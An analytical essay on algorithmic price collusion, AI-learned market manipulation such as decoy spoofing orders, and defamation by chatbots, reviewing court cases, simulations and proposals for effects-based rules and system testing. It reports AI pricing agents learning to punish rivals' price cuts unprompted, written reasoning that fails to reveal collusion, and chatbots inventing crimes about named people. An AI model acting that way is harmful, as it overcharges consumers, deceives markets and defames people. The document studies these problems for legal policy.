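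As plus factors, the guests cited years of losses after the 2008 recession and a Cendyn executive who had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". They also argued that an empty room costs a casino-hotel more than an ordinary hotel, because the casino loses gambling revenue too, so falling occupancy should have led at least one hotel to cut its rates. The Third Circuit thought this supported an inference of collusion and wrote that it could "think of no other explanation".

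The court's footnote contains one possible explanation. Gambling's share of casino industry revenue fell from about 72 percent in the 2017 figures to 55 percent in the 2019 figures, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. If rooms were becoming a more valuable business in their own right, hotels had less reason to sell them cheaply. Accounting changes could also explain some of that shift. The court didn't need to settle the point, because it had to decide only whether an agreement was plausible. The guests will need stronger proof later.

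Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Atlantic City decision as the first federal appeals ruling to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. It considers the two decisions largely reconcilable because the Atlantic City guests alleged what the Las Vegas guests had left out. That explanation seems right for the agreement and the pooled data. It is less convincing for the acceptance rate, which both groups alleged, and for the hotels' formal freedom to refuse a rate, which existed in both cities. These facts mattered in Atlantic City because they supported a claim of agreement that the Las Vegas guests had given up.

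The outcome also depended on how generously the court read the complaint. The New Jersey trial judge found no allegation that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data, but the Third Circuit found one in several paragraphs of the same complaint. It also refused to make guests explain how secret software worked before they could inspect it. Since both cases concern the same products, the evidence may show that one set of guests described them wrongly. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the ruling could set up Supreme Court review.

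### RealPage and California's new law

Pooled data was also central to the best-known American dispute over pricing software. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used confidential lease information supplied by landlords to recommend rents to their competitors. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed not to use competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and to train its models on such data only once it was at least twelve months old. It also agreed to redesign features that discouraged rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

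Tenants brought their own case in Tennessee, and 26 property companies had agreed by October 2025 to pay more than $141 million in total to settle it. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports on another possible settlement in the case. The judge refused to let state attorneys general join the negotiations but said he would consider their objections to the terms.

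Like the tenant-screening and student-loan settlements, these deals don't establish what the law requires, and trial courts have not settled it either. Arnold & Porter notes that one court treated a claim over the rent software of Yardi, a RealPage competitor, as per se price-fixing, while another dismissed a case over hotel data in March 2026. In another case against Yardi, a California state court ruled for the company in 2025 after evidence showed that its software did not use one landlord's confidential data to price another's flats. An allegation that software pools competitors' data can start a case, but someone eventually has to examine how the software works.

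California has since amended its antitrust statute through Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data, even if public, to influence a price. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which largely restates the old rule. It separately forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price.

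The ban on coercion is the larger change, because a claimant relying on it does not have to prove that rivals agreed. AB 325 does not define coercion, so courts will have to decide whether it includes practices such as scoring hotels on how often they override a rate. The law also makes cases under California's antitrust statute easier to start, though it does not change what the claimant must eventually prove. A complaint must plausibly allege a conspiracy but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

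### Rivals that never agreed

Competitors may also set prices without a shared vendor. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each earns $100 a day when they compete hard. If both charge more, each earns $150. If one undercuts the other, it earns $200 a day until the other responds, and then both go back to $100.

If the stations change prices once a day, a station that undercuts the other earns $50 more on the first day and $50 less on every later day. Each station does better to keep its price high as long as it values each day's profit at least half as much as the previous day's. If the other station's software detects the cut within an hour, the gain from undercutting shrinks from $50 to about $2. Fast reactions can therefore keep prices high without any contact between the owners.

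Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is generally lawful. Bea restated the American rule that firms may watch their competitors and act alike as a result. EU law likewise lets a firm adapt intelligently to its rivals' conduct, as long as they have had no contact that replaces competition with cooperation.

Lawyers argued over this rule long before pricing software existed. In 1962 Donald Turner, later head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that a seller in a market with few competitors can't sensibly ignore them, and that a court could hardly order it to try. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers choose to keep prices high and that the law could treat this as a form of agreement. But as a judge in the 2015 *Text Messaging* case, Posner ruled for the phone companies, asking how a firm with few competitors could choose a lawful price if tacit collusion were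 forbidden.

Learning systems widen the gap. A firm might tell its system only to maximise profit, and experiments in simulated markets suggest that such systems can settle on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. The owners of the two petrol stations may have no shared plan and may not know what their systems have learned. Even if both later find out and carry on, each knows only that its own high price is profitable. An American court would probably still call that parallel conduct. AB 325 wouldn't cover this case either, because the stations use separate algorithms and nobody has coerced anyone.

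In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, proposed a test that the Third Circuit adopted. If it would be wrong for "a guy named Bob" to collect every firm's confidential plans and tell each one what to charge, it is probably wrong for an algorithm too. The test works well when firms share a vendor. When each firm uses a separate system, there is no such intermediary, and the comparison favours the defendants because a human manager may lawfully watch a rival's prices and follow them.

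### Should the law reach them?

The economist Joseph Harrington thinks the comparison with a human manager overlooks the fact that investigators can inspect an algorithm's strategy. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), he describes collusion as a strategy that rewards a rival for keeping its price high and punishes it for cutting it. Courts look for an agreement partly because they can't see a manager's strategy. An algorithm's strategy is in its code, which an investigator can examine, or test by feeding in different market conditions and recording the prices it sets.

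He therefore proposes to ban pricing algorithms with certain properties outright, whether or not their owners communicated. Researchers would identify those properties by letting learning systems compete in simulated markets and comparing the ones that reached high prices with the ones that didn't. They would then test the effects of banning the suspect properties, including whether a ban also prevents useful pricing.

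Such a ban would not require proof of a state of mind or proof that customers had paid more in the particular case. It is closer to the rule against price-fixing, with the harmful strategy taking the place of the agreement. It would also answer Turner's objection, because a regulator can forbid a firm from running a certain kind of program without ordering it to ignore its rivals.

It is hard to tell whether a system that matches a competitor's price cut is punishing the competitor or simply competing, because both responses look the same at the time. A neural network has no written rule that would show which it is doing, and if it keeps learning after the test, the result may no longer describe it. Owners would also need a way to check their systems before using them. Otherwise, the ban would work like strict liability for whatever behavior training happened to produce.

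Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may already be able to remedy harm from coordination through a market investigation, without establishing that firms had any common understanding. In these investigations, the CMA examines whether a feature of the market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. If so, it can order changes, including the sale of part of a business. It does not fine firms in these investigations, because the aim is to repair the market rather than punish a violation.

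The CMA's predecessor used this power against cement producers in 2014. Without having to prove a cartel, it found that the structure and transparency of the British market helped the three largest producers coordinate. It required one of them to sell a cement plant, restricted the publication of recent market data and stopped suppliers from sending customers general letters announcing price rises. Germany gave its competition authority a comparable power in 2023.

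This seems the better fit for systems that learned high prices separately, because the authority can act on the effect without finding a guilty party. But it is slow, and customers get no compensation for what they have already paid. A remedy can also fail. Western Australia makes petrol stations announce the next day's price and hold it for 24 hours, so they cannot react quickly to each other's prices. Byrne and de Roos found in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019) that stations in Perth still learned to raise prices together, led by BP.

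Others would leave lawful parallel pricing alone. Bea reasoned that hotels compete by setting prices to maximise profit, and that a firm need not ignore useful information just because its competitors also have it. The International Center for Law & Economics asked the Third Circuit whether petrol stations that use the same formulas in a spreadsheet would be breaking the law. The court cites a 2019 study by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, which found that better predictions of demand can undermine collusion by making it more tempting to undercut rivals when customers will pay the most.

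These are strong reasons not to make every firm that charges high prices pay damages. They are much weaker reasons against a market investigation, which imposes no penalties and needn't begin until an authority has evidence that competition is failing.

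## Do pricing systems collude without being told to, and can anyone tell?

A ban on certain pricing algorithms, or a market investigation into them, is worth the trouble only if such systems settle on high prices by themselves. Economists have run many experiments on this, and pricing is probably the best-studied case of a system learning to do harm that nobody asked for. It is also convenient to study, because a researcher who writes the rules of a simulated market can calculate the competitive price and see how far above it the systems' prices end up.

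### The repeated pricing game

Most of the experiments use versions of the same simulated market. In the simplest version, two firms sell similar products that each cost 1.00 to make. Both set their prices at the same moment. Some customers buy from one firm or the other, the rest buy nothing, and each firm sees its rival's price before setting its next one. With 100 potential customers in each period, the profits are:

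| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

When both firms charge 1.47, neither could earn more by changing its own price alone. This Nash equilibrium is the competitive benchmark. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. At that price, each firm's profit is about half again as high as at the competitive price, and the number of customers who buy anything falls from 94 to 73.

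As with the two petrol stations in the last section, the prospect of a response can keep both prices high. If firm B answers any price cut by charging the competitive price for ever, undercutting earns firm A an extra 7.5 in one period and costs it 11.4 in every later one. A does better to keep its price high if its patience, the weight it gives to the next period's profit compared with this period's, is at least:

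7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 11.4) ≈ 0.40

If B notices only half of A's price cuts, the expected loss halves and the required weight rises to about 0.57. High prices therefore last best among patient sellers who can see each other's prices. A short price war followed by a return to high prices can also work as punishment.

Researchers often report results as a profit gain, on a scale where 0 percent is the competitive profit and 100 percent is the monopoly profit. A firm earning 28 in this example has a profit gain of 50 percent.

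### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two simple learning programs into this market. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. It kept a table of 3,375 estimates, one for the long-run value of each price after each possible pair of previous prices, and updated one estimate after every period. It chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

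Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the main case it was 85 percent.

High prices alone would not have shown that the programs were colluding, because programs that had learned badly might also set high prices. A 2008 experiment had found raised prices even among programs with no memory, which cannot punish a rival for its earlier actions. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In one, they made the programs much less patient. The profit gain fell to 16 percent, and the coarse list of available prices could explain most of the remaining gain.

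The researchers also waited until prices had settled, then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price in response, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lost money overall. This is strong evidence of reward and punishment, because the researchers caused the price cut themselves and knew that nothing else in the market had changed.

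The profit gain fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. Speed is a more serious limit, because in a typical setting the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. They began raising prices much earlier, but few firms would tolerate so much random pricing in a live market.

### Language models, and the wording of a prompt

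Language models don't need that training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the same market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its costs, up to 100 periods of market history and its own notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or suggest that the competitor was also a computer.

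The researchers compared two prompts that differed only in a few lines, running each 21 times. In the profit prompt, they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting prompt, they encouraged the agent to try risky or aggressive options and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The profit prompt produced much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to a monopolist's. The undercutting prompt gave its agents no new information, because agents with the profit prompt also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more. A manager could easily have written either prompt without expecting it to affect competition.

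Fish and colleagues found a clue to the cause in the agents' notes. They rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price than it had the first time. Concern about price wars can't be the whole explanation, since only 239 of some 88,000 sentences in the original notes mentioned them. The agents also tended to follow a rival's price down or up, and this effect faded over several periods, as would be expected if they were punishing price cuts and rewarding increases.

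The main findings held in later tests with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and got a weaker result. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt. With the profit prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The size of the problem therefore seems to depend on the model and the prompt, and a deployer usually chooses both.

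### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarcer because firms seldom disclose how they set prices. The best-known study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examines German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had detailed price data but no list of the stations that had bought the software.

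Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* how the team inferred which stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. They looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four changed within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

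Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for that, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, reasoning that headquarters often encourages or subsidises new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between price and cost, by about 15 percent. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues had estimated a 9 percent rise, so the figure depends a good deal on method.

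Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, stations with no competitor nearby should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40 percent higher than in markets where none did. Stations in markets where every station adopted also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

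This is what the repeated game predicts, and it is the best evidence that the simulations describe real pricing behaviour, but it does not show that the systems learned to collude without being told to. Nobody outside the firms knows what instructions the software had or whether neighbouring stations used the same vendor. If they did, shared data might explain part of the rise. Clark and Ershov also stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands.

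### When sellers use different systems

Many of the experiments set copies of one system against each other, but real competitors often buy different products. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when the agents differ. Two patient agents built on the same small DeepSeek model reached prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The increase shrank to 10 percent when one agent was told to consider only the current period's profit, and to 7 percent when one could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a trial-and-error program left prices 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. Pairing a larger and a smaller version of the model hardly changed the result, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

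The same study reports that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with prices 36 percent above the competitive level for three agents, 11 percent for four and 3 percent for five. These figures overstate the improvement because Keppo and colleagues measured all of them against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Against those benchmarks, the agents' prices were roughly 46, 23 and 15 percent too high. The overcharge still shrank as sellers were added beyond three, but four agents overcharged by about as much as two.

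*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude (Anthropic) | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini (Google) | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
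| Four GPT (OpenAI) | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model had a much lower profit gain, but that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. The CMA had summarised Keppo's study as finding that a greater number and diversity of agents can reduce the risk of collusion. Lee's results suggest that buying from different AI companies does not reliably reduce that risk.

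Two of Lee's findings complicate the idea of collusion. The GPT agents let prices drift so far above the monopoly level that they lost sales and earned less than they would have by competing, while customers paid more than in any other market. Once prices had settled, the Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five. Their prices stayed high with little punishment, so a rule like the one Harrington proposed, which targets strategies of reward and punishment, might not cover them.

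### How far do simulated markets resemble real ones?

A simulated market usually has a few sellers with one product each, constant costs and steady demand. Everyone can see all the prices, and no human manager steps in. Petrol stations and online marketplaces come fairly close to this, but markets where sellers negotiate prices privately do not.

Pricing algorithms collude much less when new competitors can enter the market. When Calvano and colleagues had one firm enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60 percent and punishments became mild. In Garra's experiment, a randomly appearing competitor pushed prices below the competitive benchmark. Simulations without entry therefore probably overstate collusion in markets that are easy to enter.

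The experiments may understate the risk of collusion in another respect. The experimenters fixed their prompts in advance, whereas a firm can try several and keep the most profitable. If a prompt raises profits because rivals raise their prices when the firm does, the firm may keep it without knowing why it works.

Fish and colleagues cite Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters of generative AI pricing tools. No one yet knows how often these tools raise prices by adapting to one another. The CMA wrote in March 2026 that researchers had reached no overall consensus, and the German study covers only one product in one country.

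### What the experiments mean for an intent standard

A rule that requires an agreement between rivals would not cover these results, since the people in charge asked only for profit. A court could examine the choice of prompt, but that may reveal little, because a manager who tells an agent not to undermine profitability is not planning anything with a competitor. A firm that tested both of Fish's prompts and kept the one with higher prices would know more, especially if its tests showed that rivals were following its prices. Even then, it would know only how competitors were likely to respond to its own pricing.

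*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, September 2026), a study of nine language models, found that an agent's written reasoning did not reliably show whether it was colluding. Even if it did, the reasoning would be difficult to use as evidence of intent, because it does not record the manager's thoughts and a firm acting alone may lawfully choose to avoid a price war.

A court would have more evidence to examine under an objective standard of conduct. It could ask whether a firm tested its prompt before using it, whatever anyone wanted the prompt to achieve. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company needs someone who understands its pricing technology.

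### What they mean for an effects standard

Under an effects-based rule, someone has to establish what the competitive price would have been. That price can be calculated in a simulation, but it has to be estimated in a real market. If the two firms in the worked example had costs of 1.10 and an investigator put them at 1.00, their competitive price of 1.56 would look 6 percent too high.

Xu, Wu and colleagues showed in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (July 2026) that checking price levels alone can also miss harmful coordination.

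Another difficulty is that no single deployer controls the effect. In small German markets, margins rose only once every station had adopted the software. Under a pure effects rule, a station could start breaking the law without changing anything, because a competitor had adopted the software too. That seems an unfair basis for damages, but it is no objection to a market investigation.

Still, there is some evidence that liability for effects could change how the pricing systems themselves behave. Garra found that a warning in the prompt reduced overpricing but did not end it. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the profit prompt. A real deployer would have to build that deduction into its system's objective, which would require an estimate of the overcharge.

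### Testing the system that sets the prices

The most informative evidence probably comes from controlled tests of the deployed system. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could run worrying algorithms through simulated scenarios before firms use them. The forced price cut in Calvano's experiment is a good template for such a test. A tester gives the system the same market history twice, once with a rival's price cut and once without, and compares the prices it sets over the following periods. Language models' answers vary, so the tester has to repeat the comparison many times.

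The test has to use the deployer's own prompt, because a few words can change the result. It should also include the kinds of competitor the system will meet. The CMA advises firms that use language models for pricing to stress-test the wording of their prompts and to consider adding an explicit instruction not to collude. Given Garra's result, adding that instruction is a sensible precaution, but firms should still run the test.

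Comparisons within a real market can show whether customers are paying more. The German study compared stations before and after they adopted pricing systems, adopters with non-adopters, and stations with local competitors to those without. Finding the same pattern elsewhere would be better evidence than a high price alone, because rising costs would normally affect adopters and non-adopters alike.

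Authorities can also find out who makes the decisions. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether apparent competitors rely on the same product. Xu and colleagues propose counting the independent decision-makers in a market. In one set of online auction data, they traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators.

Firms and their vendors hold most of this evidence and have little reason to volunteer it. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the federal government, suggested shifting the burden of proof if algorithmic collusion turned out to be a growing problem. Once an authority had found prohibited conduct, the firms would have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. A firm that had tested its system and kept the results could use them to try to prove this.

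## How do manipulation, defamation and criminal law cope when no person had the required state of mind?

Liability for market manipulation, defamation and most serious crimes, like price-fixing, usually depends on what someone meant or knew. Courts can infer that intent or knowledge from evidence such as a program's design or a warning that a company ignored. That evidence may not exist if a system learned the harmful behaviour by itself.

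### Decoy orders

An American statute defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, explains it with an example in which corn futures trade at $3.05 a bushel and a trader wants to buy at $3.00. He places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like many sellers, and the price falls. As soon as his small order trades, he cancels the large ones.

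Michael Coscia did this by computer for about ten weeks in 2011. A full cycle of selling high and buying back low took about two-thirds of a second, and he made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him, and he received a three-year prison sentence.

The spoofing rule depends entirely on intent. Prosecutors don't have to show that prices moved, but they must prove that the trader already meant to cancel the order when he placed it. Cancelling proves little by itself, because high-frequency traders cancel 98 percent of their orders, according to Coscia's lawyers. According to Ripple, an honest trader cancels because of something that happens after he places the order, while a spoofer never wants the order to trade.

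Coscia had commissioned his software, so its design was evidence of what he wanted. A trading system told only to make money could learn the same pattern. In a 2020 market simulation, the researcher Takanobu Mizuta found that a program learned to manipulate prices without being told to. Prosecutors in such a case would lack much of the evidence they had against Coscia.

| Evidence at Coscia's trial | Would it exist for a learned system? |
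|---|---|
| His programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy" | No, if the firm asked only for profit |
| The program cancelled large orders after a few milliseconds, when one partly traded, or once the small order had traded | As behaviour, but not as a rule that someone wrote |
| On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 percent of his small orders traded, but only 0.08 percent of his large ones | Yes |
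| Only 0.57 percent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 percent for other high-frequency traders | Yes |

The last two rows could show that a learned system's large orders were never genuine, but not that any person meant to cancel them. When investigators asked Coscia why his program cancelled large orders that were at risk of trading, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." The owner of a learned system could truthfully give much the same answer.

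That excuse weakens once the firm's staff see where its profits come from. An employer can say it kept a biased hiring model despite its effect on women, because the model was useful for other reasons. A trading firm that knows it profits from decoy orders can't say this, since cancelling those orders is how it makes the money. A jury could reasonably infer that the firm intended every later cancellation. As with audits of hiring models, a firm faces less legal risk if it never examines its model's trades.

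Another American rule narrows that gap. Since 2011 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, has banned traders from using manipulative schemes intentionally or recklessly. A trader is reckless if he departs so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe he didn't know what he was doing. A firm that ran a learning system in a futures market without checking its cancelled orders might meet that test, because spoofing is a well-known danger there. But under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, recklessness is not enough for spoofing itself, and the agency's separate rule against price manipulation still requires specific intent to create an artificial price.

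### False signals in European law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, treats placing or cancelling an order as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent. The firm has a defence if it shows that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. A separate directive requires most EU countries to criminalise serious manipulation, but only when it is intentional.

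Coscia faced both kinds of rule. He had used the same strategy on a London exchange, and in 2013 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined him about $900,000 under an earlier British version of the false-signals test. The authority concluded that he had acted deliberately, but it didn't need to show this to find a violation.

A learned system that traded as Coscia's did would probably break the European rule, whatever its owner knew. The owner would have to give a legitimate reason for the orders, and "the model found them profitable" seems unlikely to qualify. This seems a fair basis for a fine or an order to switch the system off. One trading firm lost $10,000 in an hour of dealing with Coscia, and it would have lost as much to a learned system that placed the same orders.

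It is harder to say what makes a signal false when nobody has a hidden purpose. A human trader's order is a false signal when he doesn't want to trade. An investigator could test a learned system by replaying past market data and checking what the system does when another trader is about to accept its order. If it withdraws the order every time, the order was never a real offer to trade. A system that cancels only when news changes the price would pass, so the test keeps Ripple's distinction but applies it to behaviour.

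American regulators can also avoid the question of intent by examining a firm's safeguards. In August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission applied an objective standard of conduct, imposing a $12 million penalty for inadequate controls without accusing Knight of manipulation.

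### Quoine v B2C2 and the programmer's knowledge

In a Singapore case, the court had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight cut its trading program off from outside prices, which left few orders on the exchange. The platform then force-closed some customers' loan-financed positions, buying the cryptocurrency ether for them at whatever price was available. B2C2's program sold it at 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate, because that was its built-in fallback price when it had too little market data.

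Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, which generally requires proof that one party knew the other was making a fundamental error. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were made. It asked whether he had expected that only someone acting by mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. The court found neither, so Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades. It stressed that the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and so did only what their programmers told them to do.

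That test is harder to apply when a system learns its behaviour. Suppose B2C2 had used a learning system that learned that Quoine's price feed sometimes failed, and began placing extreme offers in the market to profit from the next failure. Nobody would have written a rule whose purpose a court could examine. The developer's knowledge at the start of training would not cover a tactic the system found months later. Considering knowledge up to the time of the contract helps only if someone was monitoring the system. The owner could therefore keep money the system made by exploiting other people's mistakes.

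Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. Lord Mance's approach works better for learned behaviour because it doesn't depend on identifying when someone wrote the rule. But it also makes contracts less certain, because a firm could lose a profitable trade even if nobody there had acted dishonestly.

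### False statements by chatbots

In American defamation law, the fault a claimant must prove depends partly on who they are. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, such as a failure to check what a reasonable publisher would have checked. A public figure has to show "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is irrelevant, and recklessness here requires that the publisher had real doubts about the truth. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model had such a state of mind, so a claimant has to look for one in the company.

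Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl was suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made up the accusation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. Goldman explains in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters lost for three separate reasons: a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters had suffered no damage.

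On negligence, Walters gave no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. He argued that releasing ChatGPT was itself negligent because OpenAI knew it would sometimes produce false statements. The court said this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would be liable for every mistake no matter how much care it took.

Actual malice was even harder to prove. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters needed clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware it was probably spreading false information. He had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be wrong. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to prevent such errors as industry-leading, and Walters called no one to dispute this.

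The court was right that running a fallible model is not always negligent, but a company can still be negligent in how it runs one. With no opposing expert, nobody tested whether OpenAI could reasonably have done more. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it. He adds that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is little left to litigate. Ayres and Balkin would not let a warning excuse careless design.

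### What a complaint changes

A company can know that its model makes mistakes without knowing that it keeps making a particular one. A complaint can give the company that more specific knowledge, and two later cases against Google depend heavily on complaints.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that he publicly warned Google about false statements in December 2023 and wrote to its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. Over the next two months, he says, its AI tools accused him of sexual assault, stalking and taking part in the January 6 riot. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss his case. To win, Starbuck will have to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, because attributing it to Google as an organisation isn't enough. Adams had not seen the letters but thought it possible that the letters listed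 the same false statements and reached the right people, who then did nothing. Under Delaware's rules, that possibility was enough for the case to proceed at such an early stage.

The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog written mostly by law professors, had also suggested that continuing to publish after executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods might be enough for actual malice. But unlike a newspaper reprinting a story, an AI company may not know what it is publishing, because its model can invent a new accusation after the company has blocked the old one. Starbuck's list includes abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist and a shooting that he says never happened. If Google's staff knew that the model kept accusing him of invented crimes, that should probably count as recklessness even if they had not seen the latest accusation.

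Starbuck also relies on the AI's own statement that Google had engineered a "deliberate" bias against him. Adams declined to disregard it before the two sides had gathered evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy is more persuasive in treating such statements as red herrings, because a model that invents criminal records is an unreliable source on its maker's motives. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements by its chatbot. They settled in August 2025, and he then advised Meta on AI bias.

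The second case concerns James Keene, whose work as a prison informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Judge Thomas Durkin let most of the case go forward in September. Durkin thought *Walters* was quite different because an ordinary person who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" wants facts and has none of Riehl's reasons for doubt. Keene says he complained to Google on May 27 and May 31, 2025, and that it apologised each time, but the false summaries continued until June 27.

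A claimant who mainly wants a false statement removed may not need to prove anyone's state of mind. German courts can order a publisher to stop publishing a statement without finding fault, although damages generally require it. In 2026 a Munich court considered an AI Overview that answered searches about a publisher and the word "scam". *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* explains that the summary had confused the publisher with other companies and said it was known for "dubious business practices". The court issued a temporary injunction, treating the overview as Google's own content because it made connections that none of the linked pages contained (Moody, *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*, 2026). Google is challenging the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

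An order to stop suits learned errors well because it requires the company to fix the problem without a finding that it lied. But the order doesn't remedy harm already done, and a crude fix can block accurate information too. ChatGPT once falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. In 2024 users noticed that it stopped mid-answer whenever an answer required his name.

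### Crimes that need a guilty mind

In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court overturned Joe Morissette's conviction for stealing government property because theft requires a guilty mind. Morissette had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range in Michigan and sold them as scrap for $84. He said he had thought they were abandoned, but the trial judge wouldn't let the jury consider that. Gervais and Nay note that the Court treated criminal intent as a foundational principle.

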